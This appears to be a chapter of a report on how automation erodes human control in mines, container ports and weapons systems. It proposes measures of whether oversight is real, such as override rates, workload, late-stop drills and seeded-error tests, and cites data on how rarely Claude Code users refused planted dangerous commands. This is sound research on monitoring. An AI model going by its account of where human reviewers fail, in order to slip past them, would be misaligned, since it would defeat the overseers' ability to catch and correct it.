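Removing the driver from a vehicle is easier in a mine or container port than on a public road, because the owner can fence the site, control who enters and stop the machines when something goes wrong. Mining companies and port operators have automated much of the routine work, and people handle the exceptions, such as a wet road, a lost signal or a lorry waiting for its container.

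### Underground loaders

A load-haul-dump machine, or loader, scoops up blasted rock underground, carries it along a tunnel and dumps it. Line-of-sight remote control let the operator leave the cab and work the loader from a safer spot nearby. Cameras and a data network then let the operator move to a control room underground, at the surface or in a distant city.

Since 2006, more than 50 mines have installed loaders that can haul their loads automatically, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023). Researchers visited ten mines in four countries for the study. The operator fills the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to automatic mode. The loader drives to the dump, empties the bucket and returns to a loading point the operator has selected.

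| Arrangement | Who fills the bucket | Who hauls and dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the cab | The driver | The driver |
| Line-of-sight remote control | An operator standing nearby | The same operator |
| Control room | An operator watching video | The same operator |
| Automatic hauling | An operator watching video | Software |
| Automatic filling and hauling | Software | Software |

At the Northparkes mine in Australia, one person could run four loaders with automatic hauling, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. The machines-per-operator formula allows three if the automatic trip takes at least twice as long as filling the bucket, but it doesn't account for fatigue, which set the limit at Northparkes.

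Software also began to help with the work that people still did. Northparkes loaders were hitting tunnel walls while operators filled the buckets, so the operators suggested using the navigation scanners during manual work too. The scanners now show how close the walls are and can apply the brakes, which makes this safeguarded teleoperation.

Operators working remotely load less rock per bucket than they did from the cab. Mines still produce more overall, because the loaders can keep working through blasting and shift changes. Manufacturers now offer automatic bucket filling, which would take over the operator's last regular task.

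### Rio Tinto's trucks

Surface haul trucks went more or less directly from a driver in the cab to software. The mining company Rio Tinto began trials in 2008 in the Pilbara, an iron ore region of Western Australia. In 2015 it had 69 driverless trucks, according to Fully Loaded's *Automated mining trucks come online for Rio*. A few years later it expected to have about 130, or 30 percent of its fleet, by year's end (*Rio Tinto rolls out ‘world’s biggest robot’ in Pilbara*). BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports more than 360, about 84 percent of the fleet. Both percentages imply a total of roughly 430 trucks, so Rio Tinto mostly automated or replaced its existing fleet rather than expanding it.

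The trucks follow set courses using satellite positioning and detect obstacles with lasers and radars. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away, coordinate and monitor the trucks. With about one controller for every 25 trucks, each truck can get at most 2.4 minutes of a controller's attention per hour. By the formula, a truck that needs a minute of help must then run at least 24 minutes without any.

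The trucks need more people than that ratio implies. A controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick shared responsibility for the same 25 trucks with a "builder". Counting both gives 12.5 trucks per person, and that excludes the field staff who recover stopped trucks and report on the roads. The controller called the work "relentless", and an experienced trainer said that burn-out was common. These controllers have too much to do, whereas Bainbridge worried that supervisors would have too little.

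Rio Tinto told the BBC that nobody had lost a job because of automation. Some drivers became controllers, while others moved to different machines or to mines that still had manual trucks. A union coordinator expects job losses once these openings run out. An outsider could therefore miss the change by looking only at the size of the workforce, but would see it in a list of job titles.

### Stopping when the link fails

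A driverless mine truck stops if it loses communication. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, says that a system should shut down to a safe condition if parts of it fail. A mine can adopt this default because the main consequence of a truck stopping on a closed road is lost production. By contrast, an attack drone that aborts when jammed misses its target, and a robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance.

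The default also depends on keeping people away from the trucks. Underground mines usually close the whole section where automatic loaders work. At Rio Tinto's mine, the BBC's reporter could enter the gated zone only in a vehicle with precise satellite positioning, after a controller had confirmed by radio that it was visible in the system. The software then surrounded the vehicle with a virtual safety bubble, and trucks slowed or stopped to keep clear of it. A screen showed each truck's planned path, and every vehicle had an emergency button that could stop the system, which people near a military target do not have.

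Stopping still carries some risk. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, also in the Pilbara, trucks that lost their network connection braked at once and often left their lanes. People may also come to rely on the trucks to stop. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues describe a driver who failed to give way and passed within ten metres of a driverless truck that had stopped to avoid a collision (*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, 2024). They think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop.

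Restarting can be more dangerous, as it was for the Reaper that stalled after its link returned. In December 2019 a communications trailer failed at a Western Australian mine, and two trucks stopped only because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection. The trucks were still connected, but staff thought they had lost their connection too and could not restart, so two workers went to drive them away. Following instructions, staff deactivated the disconnected vehicles, which removed the last safety bubble holding the trucks in place. The trucks sounded their horns and resumed their last command just as the workers were about to board. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

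According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the same regulator under a later name, the trucks were in "exception" mode, not suspended, and so were unsafe to approach. Their indicator lights showed this, but the workers did not notice. The equipment had worked as designed, but the people in charge had misunderstood what would make the trucks move again. A safe stop therefore has to include a rule about what may restart the machine.

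### What the incident records say about controllers

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents involving driverless trucks in the regulator's public summaries for January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, the most common type, a human-driven vehicle entered a driverless truck's intended path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads.

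Controllers can strongly influence what a truck does without steering it. In August 2014 a controller at Jimblebar directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The truck turned across the path of a water cart at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The truck followed its instructions, so the outcome depended on the controller's decision and on the map.

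In May 2018, a mistake on the map also sent a driverless drill rig into an area where people were working. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, and the operator stopped it about 15 metres from a crewed drill. The operator could stop the rig but learned of the danger from people at the site.

Wet roads create the same dependence. A driver can see rain and slow down, but the trucks can't recognise a wet surface, so someone must set a lower speed for that stretch. A controller in Perth may not know about the rain until someone at the mine reports it.

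When one person supervises several machines, one of them can end up effectively unsupervised. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, a trainee was supervising three semi-automatic bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee was looking into a fault on one, another reversed into an excavator and kept trying to reach its programmed position for about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The bulldozers had no working collision avoidance, so they relied on the trainee, who could not watch all three closely.

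Driverless trucks still appear to be much safer overall. At Jimblebar, truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which the mine introduced them. Rio Tinto reports 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its automated sites, against 2.76 at its manual ones. These are company figures, and the sites may differ in other ways, but both comparisons show a roughly tenfold difference. They don't measure human control, since a mine can become safer while its controllers affect fewer of the trucks' movements.

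The regulator's records show more about machine faults than about what controllers contribute. Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code, a mine must report a truck that fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start. Neither category covers a controller who gives no command because they never noticed a reason to stop a truck. The code also does not apply to remote operations centres, where Rio Tinto's controllers work.

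### How a stacking crane shares its work

In some ports, cranes on rails straddle the rows of stored containers. A vehicle drops off a container at the end nearer the ship, and the crane lifts it, carries it along the row and stacks it without human help. The crane can also rearrange the stack overnight so that the next day's containers are near the lorries.

When a lorry arrives, the crane fetches its container and signals an operator in an office, who uses cameras and a joystick to lower the container onto the lorry. *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* (Angell, 2024) reports that one operator can run several cranes, depending on how busy the port is.

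The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, says that 95 percent of the cranes' work is already fully automatic. Its executive vice president, Dennis Daggett, wrote in a December 2024 statement that an operator steps in only for the last six feet above the lorry. Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* (2025) also reports that the cranes restack containers with little human involvement, while people place them on lorries.

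But the union gave no data for the 95 percent and did not say whether it meant time, distance or number of movements. If delivering a container to a lorry takes three minutes and a person controls the crane for the last 30 seconds, the delivery is 83 percent automatic. If the crane has also moved the container twice by itself, for three minutes each time, the automatic share of the total nine minutes is 94 percent. The union's figure is plausible as a share of time, but nobody appears to have published the crane logs that could confirm it.

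The remaining few percent may matter more than their share suggests, because a container above a lorry can crush its driver, while one in the stack can damage other containers. With the targeting software in Gaza, by contrast, a person approved every strike but may have changed few of them.

### The 2024–25 dispute

About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers offered a 62 percent pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides settled their other disputes, including automation, by 15 January. Daggett argued that the label "semi-automated" was misleading and asked how long before employers automated the last six feet too.

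Some evidence supports this worry. The crane maker Konecranes advertises a "step-by-step roadmap to full automation", according to Find Distributor's *Fully Automated RTGs*. But people were still loading the lorries in Virginia, where the cranes had worked since 2007, and in New Jersey, where they had worked since 2014. This may be partly because the union's 2018 contract banned full automation.

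The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), replied that most ports have little new land and must stack containers more densely. In *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future of the Maritime* (2024), USMX denied wanting to eliminate jobs and cited one terminal that had nearly doubled its volume with the cranes while its daily workforce grew from about 600 to nearly 1,200.

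If those figures are right, the terminal needed about as many workers per container as before. An unnamed terminal manager in New Jersey likewise told Angell that the cranes made very little difference to labour hours per container. The cranes seem to save land more than labour, so jobs are safe only if the port has more cargo to handle.

Automating other machines too can cut far more jobs. At the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles, port staff expected driverless container carriers and yard cranes together to reduce the need for dockworkers by 40 to 50 percent, or about 160 to 200 jobs, according to FreightWaves. The union's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about later steps than as a description of how the cranes had already affected employment.

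### What the contract fixed

The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, and members approved it the next month. Fortune (2025) summarised it as more freedom to introduce technology in return for new hires, with full automation ruled out. The text of USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 2030, is more specific:

- It bans "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction".
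- It bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships.
- New yard cranes may be remotely operated, but the operator must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement when serving ships and lorries.
- Each new yard crane needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time.
- Existing rail-mounted cranes keep their current working and staffing arrangements.

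The definition of full automation is weak, because a single button press might count as human interaction. The rule for new yard cranes is much stronger. It reverses the trend towards more machines per operator, at least during busy periods, and specifies which movements the operator must control. But it sets no minimum staffing for a crane that is only restacking containers overnight.

The contract also creates a record of each change. Before buying new technology, an employer must tell the union in writing what the current process is for each type of worker, how it will change and what staffing it proposes. If local talks fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to arbitration. The union can request an outside audit, and a terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day. Western Australia similarly treats adding autonomy to an existing mine as a substantial change, so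 the company should submit a revised plan to the regulator.

Such documents would show an investigator who did a task before and after automation, and when that changed. The public has no equivalent record when an army changes the threshold in its targeting software, and the people the army may attack have no part in negotiating the change.

Even a good staffing record shows only that an operator was present. The contract allows software to help with precise placement, and its appendix lists sensors for positioning the load and detecting obstacles. An operator could hold the joystick while the software made nearly every correction. To check whether this happened, an auditor would need the crane's logs of what the operator commanded and what the software changed.

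## What the seven cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, software has taken over work that people once did by hand, while a person remains formally in charge. The table compares how this happened, with separate rows for mines and ports because their machines work very differently. The last column gives an event that showed outsiders how much that person was doing.

| Case | Pressure that started the shift | First function handed over | Last function people keep | On lost contact | Machines per operator | Revealing event |
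|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and Reaper | Broken links, satellite delay | Steady flight | Firing | Should fly a stored route | Usually one aircraft per crew | 2016 crash of a Predator whose crew didn't know they were controlling it |
| Attack drones in Ukraine | Jamming near the target | Final approach | Choosing the target, or only an area and a type of target | Continues if locked on; otherwise probably misses | Usually one per pilot | Wreckage without antennas, 2026 |
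| Patriot | Too little time to stop a missile | Classifying tracks | A veto, or permission from headquarters | In 2003, crews could still fire in self-defence | Two operators for several launchers | Loss of the F/A-18, 2003 |
| Targeting software | More data than staff could examine | Finding and ranking targets | Approving strikes | No link to lose | Not comparable | Officers' accounts of Lavender, 2024 |
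| Waymo robotaxis | Cost of drivers | Routine driving | Answering the software's questions | Finds a place to stop | About 43 cars per agent | San Francisco power cut, 2025 |
| Tesla owners' cars | Convenience | Speed and lane keeping | Watching and intervening | No link to lose | One | Crashes with hands on the wheel and no evasive action |
| Mines | Danger, lost working time | Hauling | Setting routes and speeds, handling faults | Stops | About 25 trucks per controller | A bulldozer pushing at an excavator for 14 seconds, 2019 |
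| Ports | Shortage of land | Stacking | Placing containers on lorries | Unknown | Several cranes | None |

People keep the last function for different reasons. A Reaper's crew still decides when to fire because the Air Force has left that decision to them, whereas a Waymo agent answers questions because the software sometimes can't. Better software will gradually take over the agent's job, but the crew will keep deciding when to fire until somebody changes a rule.

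Ukraine automates the end of the flight on some attack drones and the earlier part on some cargo drones. On attack drones with terminal guidance, software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). On the cargo drones described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. Jamming probably explains the difference, because an attack drone tends to lose its link just before impact, while the ministry says its cargo drones have secure communications.

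The entries for lost contact describe what designers intended. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* reports that a Predator lost its video and command links about a minute after a new crew took over. The crew asked radar stations and a fighter to look for it along its emergency route, but nobody ever found the aircraft or a crash site.

### Testing for a common sequence

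One popular account of automation has four steps: an emergency mode becomes the normal mode, approval becomes a veto, one operator becomes responsible for many machines, and training shrinks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, gives a shorter version in which people go from approving each action to monitoring a stream of actions, and then to reading summaries afterwards. The paper attributes this shift to complacency, which affects experts as well as novices, and to machine speed, which makes approval a bottleneck.

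| Case | Emergency mode becomes normal | Approval becomes veto | More machines per operator | Training shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and Reaper | No | No | Tried several times | No clear evidence |
| Attack drones in Ukraine | Partly | No | Beginning | Yes |
| Patriot | Yes | Yes, until April 2003 | No evidence | Yes |
| Targeting software | No | No | Yes, if one counts targets | No evidence |
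| Waymo robotaxis | No | No | Yes | No evidence |
| Tesla owners' cars | No | No, drivers had only a veto from the start | No | No |
| Mines and ports | No | No | Yes, though a contract limits it at some US ports | No evidence |

No case has all four steps. Patriot comes closest, with three. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, then made it the normal mode after 1991, and then cut the crews' training and experience.

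The attack drones fit the pattern less well. Terminal guidance began largely as a response to jamming, and some drones now use it even when the link works. Pilots also get less training than before, but this is less worrying than it was on Patriot, because software has made the pilot's job easier, whereas supervising Patriot's automatic mode was harder than operating the system by hand.

Only Patriot clearly went from approval to veto. In the other cases, human approval was removed, requested less often, or given with little scrutiny. Nobody can veto what a Molniya without an antenna does, and Waymo reduced how often its cars request confirmation at dark traffic lights. In targeting, officers still approve each strike, but by one account they spend 20 seconds on it. An investigator who looks only for a switch from approval to veto would therefore miss most of these changes.

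The most common step is an increase in the number of machines per operator, and it can stall. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes equipment that let one pilot fly four Predators, attacking a target with one while the other three watched fixed sites. The equipment became operational in March 2006, and a crew soon used it over Iraq. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people instead of eight.

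Yet in 2019 the defence publication Janes reported that an earlier multi-aircraft system from General Atomics had not been adopted. The company may have meant a different system, or that this one never became standard. At the time, General Atomics was demonstrating a new version for flights between bases and routine surveillance. SOFX's *AFSOC advances with three MQ-9 Reapers controlled by single crew* describes another demonstration, in which a pilot and a sensor operator controlled three Reapers for about 30 minutes.

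Ukraine has a stronger reason to persist because it is short of soldiers. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, has a single operator run a whole raid. The defence ministry says that a battalion using the cargo system doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry gives no totals, and the battalion may also have had more drones or better weather.

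These seven cases can't show how common the sequence is, since most are well documented only because something went wrong or people fought over the change.

### Drift and deliberate choice

The four steps resemble drift, in which nobody decides on the final arrangement. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes how organisations under competitive pressure gradually move towards the limit of safe operation, and how each small change makes the next easier to justify. The rival explanation is that somebody wanted the final arrangement and ordered it.

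Many of the steps were clearly deliberate. The Pentagon told the Air Force to fit automatic landing years before it did. Rio Tinto bought its driverless trucks, and the builders of the Molniya must have known what they were giving up when they left out the antenna. Calling these steps drift would obscure who was responsible for them.

Ukraine chose the direction of its overall programme deliberately, but did not settle in advance how much a pilot should still decide. CSIS found that the military's central aim was to remove soldiers from direct combat, and that commanders already bought equipment with this in mind, though they had no written strategy. Competition with Russia, the market and China's ban on exporting key parts all influenced what engineers built.

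Patriot is harder to classify. Hawley writes that engineers included the automatic mode because Safeguard's was available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency. Even before Patriot entered service, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. People also chose each later step, but Hawley describes no moment when anyone decided that less experienced crews should supervise a more automatic weapon. This combination fits the idea of drift.

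*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a third explanation, that military accidents stem from the way armed forces buy and develop software. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design. Hawley similarly criticizes an "irreversible waterfall" from written requirements to use in the field. This explains why Patriot's crews were given an automatic mode with so few chances to intervene, but not why the Army then trained them less.

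The technology also does not determine how people use it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can employ the same tools very differently. Choices about training and procedures are choices about human control, even when nobody thinks of them that way.

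### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known explanation of how an organisation can come to accept a danger without deciding to. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarises her findings. Engineers knew of a problem with the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. They made repeated fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review started from the previous one's conclusion, so the standard slipped without anyone noticing how far.

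Before Challenger's last flight, engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Vaughan had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules, but found from the records that people had followed NASA's usual procedure. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that there were "no rule violations, no conspiracy". NASA had come to treat a departure from its original idea of a safe seal as normal.

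Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, list four mechanisms from this research: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps warnings from the people who decide, and oversight that loses its independence. They cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They acknowledge that their own case studies show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

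False assurance describes the Patriot case well. The Army advised against automatic mode early on, so later practice can be compared with that advice. Its trust in the system grew because the near misses of 1991 had not ended in a shootdown. At NASA, people urging caution ended up having to prove that a launch was unsafe. Hawley was in a similar position in 1992 and "got nowhere" with the Army's system and training developers. When Major General Vane asked for a study after the shootdowns, one of his concerns was "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

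At Minab, an analyst's correction reportedly never reached the decision-makers. This resembles the third mechanism, though a single lost correction doesn't show that an organisation's standards had slipped over time.

Vaughan's idea doesn't apply to automation that was openly ordered, such as Rio Tinto's trucks. It also fits Lavender poorly if, as the officers said, the army knew the lists' error rate when it approved them. That would be a conscious decision to accept the errors, which is much closer to what Vaughan had expected to find at NASA. The San Francisco power cut is different because the confirmation step that overloaded Waymo's agents was a precaution.

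The idea also applies only where there was an original standard. For roughly 20 years, air defence crews worked under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, so they had no clear rule to depart from. Bode and Watts's account of a norm that grew out of practice explains such cases better.

Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. Vaughan published the Challenger study in 1996, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after again accepting a known fault, this time insulating foam that came loose during launch. Hawley warned about Patriot 11 years before the Army shot down the Tornado.

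### Where people kept or regained control

In April 2003 the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire. In 2025, dockworkers won a contract that requires an operator for each new yard crane while a terminal is serving ships and lorries. Some Ukrainian units have kept control by replacing the radio link with fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are now fibre-optic, up from about 20 percent.

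All three measures changed what the machine could do without a person, instead of relying on a supervisor to pay more attention. By contrast, cars still crashed after Tesla strengthened its warnings in the 2023 recall, and Patriot's first fix failed because it depended on an officer remembering how the launchers would behave.

The people who insisted on these measures also had power and something to lose. The Air Force had operational control of Patriot, the dockworkers could strike, and drone units were losing aircraft to jamming. Each group accepted a drawback in missile defence, labour or the weight of a cable. The gains may not last, as War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, reported that countermeasures to fibre-optic drones were already in development.

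Bode and Watts argue that a person in control of a weapon must understand how the system makes its decisions, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's conclusions. The Air Force's order mainly helped with the second condition, since headquarters could see more of the air traffic than an isolated battery could. The port contract guarantees that an operator is present, but not that the operator can meet any of these conditions.

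Better habits can work too, although they are harder to maintain. Hawley points to nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks, where crews stay wary of small errors for years. Some of these organisations had to build separate cultures that put them at odds with their parent services. Hawley judged that Patriot units had not managed this.

### Losing control without losing safety

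People can lose control of a machine even as it becomes safer. Rio Tinto reports far fewer near-collisions at its automated mines than at its manual ones, although its controllers have little time for each truck.

Human control can make a system less safe. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. A supervisor catches half of them but also wrongly overturns one in every 1,000 correct decisions, which adds about 100 new mistakes. The total rises to about 150, so removing the supervisor would make the system safer, even though they have real influence over it. The Waymo car in Austin, for example, passed the school bus only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Hawley also warns of missile crews who trust the automation too little to let it act in time.

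For weapons, better performance doesn't necessarily mean greater safety. Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to hit what its pilot has marked. This helps nearby civilians if it prevents stray explosions, but harms them if the pilot marked the wrong vehicle.

A good safety record also reflects the conditions in which the system operated. Waymo's cars coped with the San Francisco power cut until requests for help overwhelmed the company's agents. Hundreds of vehicles running the same software can all get into difficulty at once, whereas human drivers usually make mistakes separately. Someone therefore needs to be able to stop the whole fleet safely, even if the software drives better than any person. At Rio Tinto's mine, a worker can do this with an emergency button, without having to drive better than the trucks do.

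## Measurements that show whether human control is real

A safety record measures a machine and its supervisor together, so it can't show what the supervisor contributes. The indicators below measure that contribution separately. Most need only logs, a clock and some planned tests, but each can mislead when used alone.

| Indicator | What it measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome if the person does nothing | Whether the machine stops or proceeds without human input | Settings, and test runs with nobody at the console |
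| Time margin | Spare time to judge a case and intervene | Time stamps, link delay, timed trials |
| Override rate | Share of machine decisions that a person rejects, changes or stops | Log of recommendations and final actions |
| Workload | Share of the operator's time that incoming work takes up | Items per hour, minutes per item |
| Human inputs | How often people act, and what they change | Log of each command and the machine's response |
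| Manual takeover | Whether the operator can take control and finish safely | Unannounced drills |
| Late stop | The last moment at which a stop command still changes the outcome | Stop commands sent at different points in test runs |

### The outcome if the person does nothing

Testers can check whether the machine needs a person's consent to act by running it in safe conditions while nobody touches the console. If it carries on anyway, the person has at most a veto. Testers should repeat the run with the link cut, because a machine that waits for consent while connected may behave differently when disconnected.

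A machine that waits for consent can still be under nominal control if the person always says yes. To check for this, the owner needs a record of what the machine would have done by itself, made before the person responds. Then

effect of the person = errors without the person − errors with the person.

The result can be negative if a supervisor overturns more good decisions than bad ones. The calculation requires someone to work out afterwards which decisions were wrong. That is easy for a container in the wrong stack, but much harder for an air strike if nobody later confirms who was in the building.

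### Time and workload

The time margin is

time available − link delay − time needed.

Suppose a machine acts after ten seconds unless someone vetoes the action, the communication link takes up two seconds, and a person usually needs six to judge a case. That leaves a margin of two seconds. If one case in ten is unusual and takes 12 seconds to understand, the person will be too late every time one occurs, even though the average margin is positive. Machines are often least reliable in unusual cases, so trials should time people on the machine's mistakes as well as on its routine output.

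A wide margin doesn't show that anyone used the time. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, although there was no incoming missile to force a quick decision. Logs can record how long an item stayed on the screen, but not whether the reviewer was reading it.

Workload is

items per hour × minutes per item ÷ 60.

A reviewer who receives 100 recommendations an hour and spends 30 seconds on each is busy 83 percent of the time. If twice as many arrive, the work takes 167 percent of the available time, so either a queue builds up or the reviewer starts to skim. The limits on how often Waymo's agents could help each car came from the same arithmetic. Skimming also distorts the measure. At 100 recommendations an hour, cutting the time per item from 30 seconds to ten lowers the calculated workload from 83 to 28 percent, but only because the reviewer is looking less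 carefully.

Averages over a whole work shift can hide a decline in performance during it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport baggage screeners whose detection of prohibited items began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The first drop was 2 percent, but the decline then accelerated. A low workload isn't necessarily better, because people struggle to stay attentive when little happens, as Bainbridge described.

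### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and its reviewers reject 12. An independent audit then finds that 5 percent of the recommendations were wrong, which makes 500 errors. Even if all 12 rejections were correct, the reviewers caught at most

12 ÷ (10,000 × 0.05) = 2.4 percent of the errors.

If a machine makes errors in 0.1 percent of 10,000 outputs, an operator who rejected 12 outputs could have caught all ten errors. At a higher error rate, the same 12 rejections could have missed most of the errors, so an auditor can't interpret an override rate without an independent estimate of the machine's error rate.

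The rate also depends on what people are reviewing. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, reject 3 percent of its requests for permission to act but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic thinks many users click through the permission requests by reflex. That is plausible, but most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. The two rates alone can't show how much of the difference comes from inattention.

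A high override rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since the reviewer may be rejecting sound recommendations.

### Commands, takeovers and stops

An auditor interpreting a log of human inputs needs to know what each input changed, so for every command the log should record what the machine was about to do, what the person ordered and what the machine then did. A port crane's operator might move the joystick hundreds of times an hour while software makes nearly every real correction. But one command that changes a truck's destination may determine what the truck does for the next half hour.

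The auditor should also break the inputs down by what the machine recommended. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at employers who use software to score job applicants. Most said their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who studies the candidates marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Counting the applications the manager opened would hide this, because a glance would count the same as a careful review.

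Manual takeover is a skill, so the owner has to test it in practice. In a useful drill, the operator doesn't know when control will pass to them and has to find out what the machine is doing before steering it. The tester records how long the operator takes to gain stable control and whether they finish safely. A scheduled drill overstates this ability because the operator is already alert. Thirty drills without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten. An operator who takes over perfectly when told to may still fail to notice when a takeover is necessary.

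In the late-stop test, testers send stop commands at several points in the task, including near the end. Suppose a task has an irreversible effect after 60 seconds. The person takes three seconds to react, the link takes one, and the machine takes four to halt. The person can prevent the effect only if the danger is visible by the 52nd second. After that, the stop button still works, but pressing it is too late to prevent the effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the similar point that an AI agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying the person.

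A stop that works on the test range may fail in the field, because testers usually have a good link and a drone over a front line may have none. Testers should also check what happens after the stop, because the haul trucks in Western Australia stopped as designed and then resumed their last command.

### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, the organisation adds known mistakes to the reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer catches. This measures the reviewer's performance directly, even if nobody knows how often the machine is wrong.

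Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted errors. At 95 percent confidence, their true catch rate is between about 13 and 29 percent. This rate can be used to estimate the total number of errors from the 12 rejections. If all 12 were correct and the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones, the system made about 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 errors, and reviewers missed about 48 of them. The range for the catch rate implies a total of roughly 40 to 90 errors, before allowing for chance variation in the number of rejections. If an independent audit finds 500 errors, the planted errors were probably much easier to catch than the real ones.

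For years, airports have tested screeners with software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, typically in 1 to 4 percent of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted the item. In the European Union, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold must have extra training.

The best evidence that these scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They collected scores from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, covering almost 1.2 million planted images. They compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose planted-image scores were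 one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

But the planted images were easier to catch than the items in the covert tests, of which screeners caught 79 percent. An earlier study at another airport found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a screener who catches 90 percent of planted images would catch 90 percent of real threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners or tracking them over time.

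Comparing individuals takes many planted errors. The researchers found that about 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took 159 to 324 images, depending on the period. A targeting officer who reviews 60 names a day, with errors planted in 3 percent of them, would need about 56 working days to see 100 errors.

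Planted errors can also change the behaviour they measure. People are worse at spotting errors when they are rare, so planting more of them keeps reviewers alert. An organisation that runs the test for one week a year may therefore measure more attention than its reviewers maintain in the other 51. Screeners may also relax after the software tells them that a suspicious item wasn't planted, even though it could be real.

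The test must also include correct items, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The airport's software did not provide a usable false-alarm rate, which limits what can be concluded from its scores. Planted errors must also be unable to cause harm if the reviewer misses them. At an airport, the false gun exists only on the screen. A false name on a strike list is far more dangerous, so a military would have to remove it automatically after the review or run the test on a separate copy of the system.

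Anthropic ran a test of this kind on 1,053 paid professional testers who were using Claude Code. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check by default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. These limitations are still unlikely to explain why six out of seven people approved a command that was meant to look dangerous.

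The same experiment gives a rare estimate of how much human review adds to an automatic check. Anthropic's automatic check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Adding the testers' refusals to the automatic check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

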